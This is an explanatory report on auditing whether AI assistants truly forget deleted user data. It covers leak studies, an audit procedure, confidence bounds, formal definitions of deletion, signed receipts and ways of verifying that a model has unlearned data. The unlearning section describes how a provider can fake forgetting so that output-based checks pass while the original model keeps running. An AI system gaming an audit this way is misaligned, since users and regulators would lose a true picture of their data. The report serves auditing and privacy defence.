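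An assistant can also reveal facts through its actions. In a separate test with Gemini's memory intact, the researchers had it send emails and checked them for planted facts that the current conversation hadn't mentioned. The target fact appeared in 31.9% of cases, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. The other four assistants didn't complete such tasks on their own. This test doesn't measure deletion, but a deletion audit limited to chat replies would miss leaks of this kind.

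### How far to trust the audit's figures

Jarin and colleagues don't report using a control account that never received the planted facts, and an assistant could guess some of those facts, such as gender, religion and marital status. Copilot's results offer a partial check. With the same two invented users, its rate was only 1.9% after pasted text, so lucky guesses can't explain the 23.8% after ordinary chats. ChatGPT has no comparably low figure on direct questions, so guesses may account for some of its 27%, but they are a poor explanation for more specific leaks, such as ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa.

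The gap between Copilot's two figures is odd, but the test had only two invented users, so one slow or failed deletion could have caused it. Asking thousands of questions about the same two users doesn't solve this problem.

The researchers also may not have deleted everything. Gemini's option for deleting memories was unavailable to them, so they could delete only the chats. In ChatGPT they deleted all chats and saved memories, but OpenAI's list also includes the memory summary. If a summary survived, the audit measured how hard it is to find every copy, which matters to users but is a different problem from a delete button that doesn't work.

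The 48-hour wait also limits the conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves 30 days to clear deleted chats, and Google generally takes two months. The audit therefore shows what the assistants could still use two days after deletion, but not whether the companies missed their deadlines. The result is still bad, because most users would expect an assistant to stop using a deleted fact straight away.

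GPT-4.1 graded the answers and matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500, which is accurate enough for ChatGPT's figures. But grading errors alone could produce Claude's rates of 0.3% and 0.6%. For Claude, the finding that all five products leaked therefore depends mainly on the 5% rate after pasted text.

### What a control account adds

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that FORGETMENOT lacks. The researchers gave an assistant a secret code, let the system write a summary containing it, and then deleted the original message. A matching control assistant went through the same steps with a harmless message. They used two sets of 200 invented profiles. One direct question recovered the code in 68% of cases in the first set and 64% in the second, and in none of the controls.

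Those rates don't predict how often a commercial product would fail, because the researchers deliberately left a word-for-word summary in place. After they deleted the affected summaries and rebuilt them from the remaining messages, they recovered nothing. The controls show that the codes came from the deleted message and not from guessing.

The experiment also showed how an audit can wrongly report that a deletion succeeded. The scoring software was designed for answers in a particular format. In one set of trials, it recorded no leaks for two of the three models tested, although the code appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's.

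Asking an assistant about a secret can also put the secret back in its memory. When Saleh and colleagues let the system save a code that a test question had recovered, the Qwen model gave the code in a later session in all 76 cases, compared with 64 when the system saved nothing. The effect was weaker or absent in the other two models.

In another trial, the system stored only the three separate parts of each code and the rule for joining them. The models still reassembled between 61.5% and 99% of the codes. With one part missing, they recovered no complete code but usually revealed the other two parts. An audit that counts only complete answers would miss these partial leaks. If an assistant has forgotten that Nadia is leaving her job but still has a record that she is seeing a recruiter, the forgetting is incomplete.

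Saleh and colleagues had no account that received the secret and kept it, so they can't tell how often their questions would have succeeded without any deletion. BEMULA has that comparison but lacks an assistant that never received the fact. A good audit needs to compare the assistant being tested with one that kept the fact and one that never received it.

### A procedure for an auditor

1. **Open accounts in threes.** One account will receive the facts and delete them, another will receive and keep them, and the control account will never receive them. They should have the same plan, region and settings, and otherwise hold the same conversations.
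2. **Plant facts that nobody would guess.** "Plans to leave her job" is too common. "Plans to move to Tromsø and restore church organs" is better, and more natural than a random code, which a filter for account numbers might block. Some facts should appear in passing, some more than once, and some in a file. Only invented people should appear in them.
3. **Confirm storage.** Ask about each fact in a later conversation and set aside any that the assistant can't recall, since it can't forget what it never stored. A temporary ChatGPT chat with access to memory is suitable for this, but in Claude the auditor has to use an ordinary chat and delete it with the rest.
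4. **Delete the facts as the provider instructs, and record each step with its date.** Typing "forget that", deleting one memory and deleting everything are separate tests and need separate accounts.
5. **Wait.** Test some accounts after two days, to learn whether the assistant has stopped using the facts. Test others once the provider's stated period is over, to learn whether anything has come back. Using different accounts for the two dates keeps the first round of questions from affecting the second.
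6. **Ask in several ways.** Start with open questions, continue with direct ones, then set tasks in which the fact would be useful, including an email to an address the auditor controls. Different questions bring out different facts. Replika never gave a user's legal name in answer to direct questions, but did so 75% of the time under pressure. Questions that contain the fact should come last, mixed with false alternatives, because they supply the answer and an agreeable assistant may confirm anything.
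7. **Read the replies themselves.** Two people who don't know which account a reply came from should look for complete, partial and paraphrased disclosures. Software can help them sort the replies.
8. **Compare the three accounts, and check for damage.** The assistant should still know the facts that nobody deleted and be able to learn new ones.

Where the provider offers a data export, the auditor should search that too. Anthropic includes memories in its exports. If a planted fact appears in the export, it has not been fully deleted, but its absence is only weak evidence of deletion. Checking logs and backups would require the provider's internal records.

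Nadia can't do all this, but she can run a small version by opening a temporary ChatGPT chat that uses her memory and asking, "What do you know about my career?" She shouldn't ask an ordinary chat, "Have you forgotten that I'm leaving my job?", because that would put the plan back into her history. If the plan comes up in the temporary chat, the deletion has failed, but if it doesn't, she has learned only that one question didn't bring it up.

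### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor plants 60 facts, deletes them all and finds no leaks. If each fact independently has a probability $p$ of leaking, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest leak rate that the result still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

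A perfect score on 60 facts is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of facts gives a quick estimate of this limit. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 facts, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Some calculators give 6% for 60 facts because they use a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end.

The calculation fails if the facts aren't independent. Sixty facts in one account may all sit in the same summary, which the provider either deletes or doesn't. In that extreme case the auditor has observed one deletion, not 60, and the same formula allows a failure rate of up to 95%. For cases in between, statisticians estimate an effective number of facts:

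$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of facts, $m$ is the number in each account, and $\rho$ measures how strongly facts in the same account share an outcome, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With ten facts in each of six accounts and $\rho = 0.5$, the 60 facts provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, so a test that finds no leaks can't rule out a leak rate as high as roughly 24%. Asking about each fact in five ways makes a leak easier to find, but the sample is still 60 facts, not 300.

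Xie and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole conversations instead of single questions when they calculate uncertainty. With DeepSeek, LangMem scored 31.0 overall and the model given the whole conversation scored 28.5, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to 7.6, so they treat the two as tied.

A leak rate is also lower than the share of facts that remain in the store, because the auditor's questions miss some of them. If the questions bring out only a quarter of what remains, a leak rate of 5% means that 20% of the facts are still there. The auditor can estimate how much the questions miss by asking the same questions of the account that kept its facts. That estimate is probably too low, since fragments left after a deletion are harder to retrieve than intact memories.

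An apparent leak is stronger evidence that deletion failed when the fact is hard to guess. If an assistant mentions Tromsø and church organs after deletion, one reply is enough to show that the deletion failed. A vegetarian diet is easier to guess, so the auditor has to compare the tested accounts with controls, and small differences are weak evidence. For example, if six of 60 answers are correct in the tested accounts and one of 60 in the controls, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, even if all the answers were independent.

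## Evidence of deletion from inside the system

An auditor who questions an assistant sees only its answers, which the provider controls. *Beyond Private Training* (2026) describes a failure that questioning cannot reveal. When a memory system filters deleted items out of its search results, the search can still read a deleted embedding and compare it with nearly every new query. Nadia's job plan would never appear in a reply, but the system would keep processing it, and only someone who could observe the search would notice.

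Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, point out that a company generally can't prove to a user that it deleted something, because it could have made a secret copy. The exceptions they mention, such as a device with a known storage limit, don't apply to cloud providers. Evidence from inside the system can still expose careless deletion, and it makes lying about deletion harder and riskier.

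### Two definitions of deletion

Garg and colleagues define deletion as leaving no trace. They compare a real world, in which a user shares data and later has it deleted, with an ideal one, in which the user never shared it. Let $s$ be everything the provider stores after the deletion and $v$ everything that other people have seen. Deletion succeeds if no test $D$ can tell the two worlds apart, except with a negligible advantage $\varepsilon$:

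$$\big|\Pr[D(s_{\text{real}}, v_{\text{real}}) = 1] - \Pr[D(s_{\text{ideal}}, v_{\text{ideal}}) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose a storage company keeps files side by side on a disk and erases one of them. The gap is a trace of the file, because it shows how large the file was and perhaps whose it was. The company would also have left a trace if it had shown the file to anyone else, even before the request to delete it.

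That second condition rules out any service where people read one another's posts. In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) therefore propose a looser definition, "deletion-as-control". The provider may use the data freely until the deletion, but what it stores afterwards must have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve the deleted person. To test this, they replay everyone else's messages, unchanged, to a fresh copy of the system.

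The system makes random choices, $R$, so the replay may use different ones, $R'$. It must end in the same state as the real system with probability at least $1-\delta$, and $R'$ must look like ordinary chance. For every event $E$,

$$\Pr[R' \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R \in E] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with $R$ and $R'$ exchanged. If Alice posts on a public bulletin board, Bob copies her post into his own, and Alice then deletes her account, the board must remove her post but may keep Bob's. His message is part of the replay.

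An assistant's memory could meet the stricter definition if Nadia deleted her whole account and the provider had never shared her data, but not if she deleted only one topic that the assistant had already used. Applying the definition to the job plan alone means treating her messages about the plan as the deleted user and the rest of her messages as the outside world. The assistant revealed the plan to that outside world when it advised her to buy monthly train tickets because she might be leaving. Any memory that is useful across conversations will reveal information in this way.

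Deletion-as-control is the better standard for a single topic. Under it, Nadia's later messages stay, but the provider removes the advice about tickets and rewrites any summary that drew on the plan. Its indexes and files must also match what the remaining messages could have produced. Both definitions cover everything the provider stores, including logs and backups, so even a well-run deletion on September 10 would be incomplete until the last backup expires in March 2027.

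Both definitions also cover trained models. They let a provider keep a model it trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. A provider that trained without it has to retrain the model or make it unlearn the data.

### Logs and signed receipts

The minimum evidence of deletion a system can return is a status code. According to Mem0's developer guide, a successful deletion returns a "204" response, the standard web code for a request that succeeded and has no content to send back. Mem0 also warns in the guide that conversation logs, analytics, file uploads, backups and training pipelines need their own erasure controls. A developer who shows users the word "deleted" after receiving that code could still have copies in all five places.

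According to Ameur and colleagues, ForgetAgent, which P. Singhal published in 2026, deletes an item from each layer of an assistant's memory and issues a receipt. They object that this kind of deletion depends on trusting the store afterwards.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a receipt in more detail. The software lists every store that has to erase the item, has each one erase it, and then queries the underlying tables again instead of relying on the first report. If any store still has part of the item, the receipt can't record a complete erasure. The software then seals the receipt with a code computed from the installation's secret key. The process doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines.

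The seal protects the receipt from later changes by anyone without the key. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on a memory architecture, proves this for a similar design and notes that the seal doesn't establish that the receipt was true, that the code behind it was correct, or that nobody stole the key. A provider with the key could copy Nadia's plan, delete the original and seal an accurate-looking receipt.

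A provider can link log entries by including in each one a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry, so that removing or reordering entries breaks the chain. But *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) warns that a compromised store could roll back its data and its log together. Restoring a backup from September 9, for example, could bring back Nadia's plan and remove the entry that recorded its deletion. To expose such a rollback, an outside party can hold the latest fingerprint, which the older log would not match.

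### What an auditor can inspect

An independent auditor can check the stores directly instead of relying on the provider's account. The most useful method is to plant facts and then search the raw files for them. Ameur and colleagues used this method and found that mem0 had kept deleted text. In a longer test of 60 messages, six secrets were still in its history file.

The auditor can also watch the search. *Beyond Private Training* recommends checking whether an item is still live before comparing it with a query, and issuing a certificate that lets outsiders verify that the search never scored a deleted item. This would catch the problem that questioning the assistant misses, but it covers only the search.

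*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) finds that two other schemes are narrow in the same way. One tests that the assistant no longer reads a deleted item, and the other certifies properties of the memories that a search returns. Neither verifies that the information is gone from the other places an assistant may have put it, such as its standing prompt, its weights or the skills it has written for itself. An auditor needs a complete list of those places, and usually has to get it from the provider. The provider may carelessly leave out a forgotten analytics database or deliberately hide a copy.

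Even a correct inspection may check less than the user asked about. In the Gemma experiment described earlier, Ramesh confirmed that the software had made exactly the intended edit. Across 32 test questions, its output differed from an independent calculation by at most $6.5 \times 10^{-11}$ on a standard measure, far below the tolerance of $10^{-6}$. But the calculation took the remaining entries as given, so it couldn't detect the traces his attack found.

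A certificate can also go out of date. Ramesh (2026), in *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, constructs a memory with three entries in which removing one does not change the current output. After a later addition to the memory, the removed entry would have changed the output. A certificate should therefore identify the version of the memory it covers.

### Destroyed keys and attested code

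Evidence that a provider has destroyed an encryption key also covers the provider's backups. Ameur and colleagues claim that an operator using LinEra, their system of linked keys, can show that no key exists anywhere that can decrypt a forgotten message or the memories derived from it. They add that even the operator cannot decrypt them afterward.

Their proof supports less than that, because the operator had the master secret before the deletion and could have copied it or accidentally left it in a backup. Keeping the secret in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them, makes copying much harder but requires trusting the manufacturer and whoever set the device up. Even with the module, the model needs readable text to answer Nadia, so the provider's software could save her message before anyone destroys a key.

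Hardware attestation addresses part of this problem. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can compare the fingerprint with that of published code to confirm that this code ran on a genuine chip.

This doesn't show that the code was correct. A program that fails to delete summaries still gets a valid signature every time. A dishonest provider could run the approved program on one copy of Nadia's data and keep another, or save her messages before they enter the protected area. It could also give the program an old encrypted copy of the memory, unless a hardware counter or an outside record shows that the copy is out of date.

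Attestation is most useful when Nadia's device encrypts her messages so that only the approved program can read them, and that program handles the memory, the model and the deletion. The provider would then have no chance to copy the text before the program received it. She would still depend on the chip's security and on experts who had read the code, but no longer on the provider's word about what its servers do.

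### Receipts that keep the secret

A receipt that reads "Deleted on September 10: plans to leave her job" still records her plan. Mem0's history file has this flaw. A receipt with no details avoids this, but then nobody can tell which memory it refers to.

One remedy is to keep a hash of the memory instead of its text. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) proposes deleting the content but leaving the hash in the audit chain, so the chain stays intact. It leaves open whether this satisfies the GDPR's right to erasure. This is doubtful because someone who suspects that Nadia is leaving can compute the hash of "plans to leave her job" and see whether it matches the stored one. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number before computing the hash and destroying the number afterwards. But then the hash can no longer prove what the provider deleted, which was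 the reason for keeping it.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* recommends identifying records by codes that reveal nothing, encrypting detailed receipts, keeping auditors separate from the staff who run the system, and deleting the records on a schedule. These precautions are sensible, but the receipt still shows that Nadia had something deleted.

Training records raise a similar difficulty. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to repeat a language model's training with blanks in place of the deleted examples. This doesn't require the deleted text, but the training plan may keep each deleted example's identifier to mark its place. If another file connects that identifier to Nadia, the two together still show that her chat was in the training data.

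Read literally, the two formal definitions rule out even a receipt saying only that something was deleted, since the provider would have no such record if Nadia had never shared the plan. Garg and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which the provider may remember that it deleted something but not what. This is the right standard for an assistant, because Nadia needs some proof of deletion and the provider needs a list of deletions to apply again if it restores a backup.

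The provider doesn't have to keep its copy forever. *MMLA* proves that no system can keep a record of an unlimited number of deletions with fixed total resources, so some limit is unavoidable. For the job plan, the natural end date is March 2027, when the last backup expires. If the provider signed Nadia's copy so that anyone could check the signature with its public key, she could still prove later that it had issued the receipt.

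### Verifying that a model has unlearned

Deletion is hardest to verify for data that went into a model's weights. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show how easily a provider can fake it with image classifiers. To fake forgetting a whole category, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. To fake forgetting individual images, they left the model unchanged and intercepted questions about those images, returning answers typical of images it had never seen. Checks based only on the model's output accepted the fakes about 97% of the time.

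Their alternative compares the original and the unlearned model from inside. For each forgotten image, it measures four things:

- which units respond most strongly;
- how far the internal representation has moved;
- whether its nearest neighbors have changed;
- how closely similar images still surround it.

At least two of these must have changed more for the forgotten images than for comparable images the model was supposed to keep. The method was right in 98.9% of tests on whole categories and 94.9% of tests on individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

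The auditor has to trust the software that reports this internal activity and trust that the provider uses the model it submitted. The method also requires the original model and the forgotten data. To have her chats checked this way, Nadia would have to let the provider keep them and the model trained on them until the audit was over.

For language models, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested whether a provider could produce evidence of unlearning at all. They measured how much less probable each answer became after unlearning:

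$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\Big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the answer, and $A$ covers the answer's tokens, the words or parts of words the model produces one at a time. The original model is $\theta_0$ and the unlearned one is $\theta_u$. If $G$ is high for the data a user wanted removed and near zero for everything else, the provider can show that the change was specific to the request. None of the 11 unlearning methods tested produced this evidence while also forgetting well, preserving other knowledge and hiding from outsiders what had been removed.

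Their solution shows that such evidence can mean little. They first trained the unlearned models that lacked a clear gap between the two kinds of data to produce one, which raised one method's score for separating them from 0.62 to 1.0. Then, to keep the gap from showing in replies, they had the original model write the answers and used the unlearned one only to reject drafts that contained forgotten material. The audit score is nearly perfect, but the model that learned the data is still running, so this report classes the method as silencing. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that someone who obtained the weights could use the gap to extract the data that users had asked to have deleted.

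Cryptography offers firmer evidence at a high price. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

1. The provider commits to its training data and model by publishing fingerprints that it can't change later.
2. When a user asks for deletion, it retrains the model without that user's data.
3. It publishes a proof that the new model came from the original data minus the deleted part.

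A provider could still cheat by training on small batches of examples chosen to leave out the deleted data but change the model in almost the same way. Wang and colleagues counter this by making the selection verifiably random and checking for examples that closely duplicate the effect of the deleted ones. They accept that nothing can stop a provider from secretly passing the data to someone else. The proof also applies only to the model the provider committed to, so users need separate evidence that this is the model answering them. And the method requires retraining from scratch, so it isn't practical for large language models.

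None of these studies verified unlearning in a commercial assistant. If a provider has trained a model on Nadia's chats, the most credible evidence she can expect is a record that the provider has stopped using that model and trained its successor without her chats.

### What to ask for after the job plan is erased

The evidence worth requesting depends on the powers of the person or body requesting it. Nadia can ask questions but can't inspect a server. A data-protection authority can demand access to a company's data and equipment, and a court can also compel testimony and punish people who lie.

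| Who asks | Evidence to request | What it would establish | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | A signed receipt with a date and reference number, but no description of the plan | That the provider told her it had deleted the item on September 10 | That the statement was false |
| Nadia | A list of remaining copies and their end dates: logs until October 10, backups until March 2027, and any model trained on her chats | When each known copy should be gone | A copy the provider has overlooked |
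| Regulator | A full list of data stores, and a search of their raw files for facts planted in test accounts | Whether ordinary deletion works in those stores | An unlisted store, or special treatment of the test accounts |
| Regulator | Key-management records, and attestation that matches code an expert has reviewed | Which code ran, and whether keys could leave the hardware | A copy from before the deletion |
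| Court | Log fingerprints held by an outside party, and sworn testimony from the engineer responsible | Whether the deletion came before or after an order to preserve evidence | False testimony |
| Court | An independent expert's search of live systems, backups and data set aside for lawsuits | Whether the plan is still in any of those places | A copy somewhere else |
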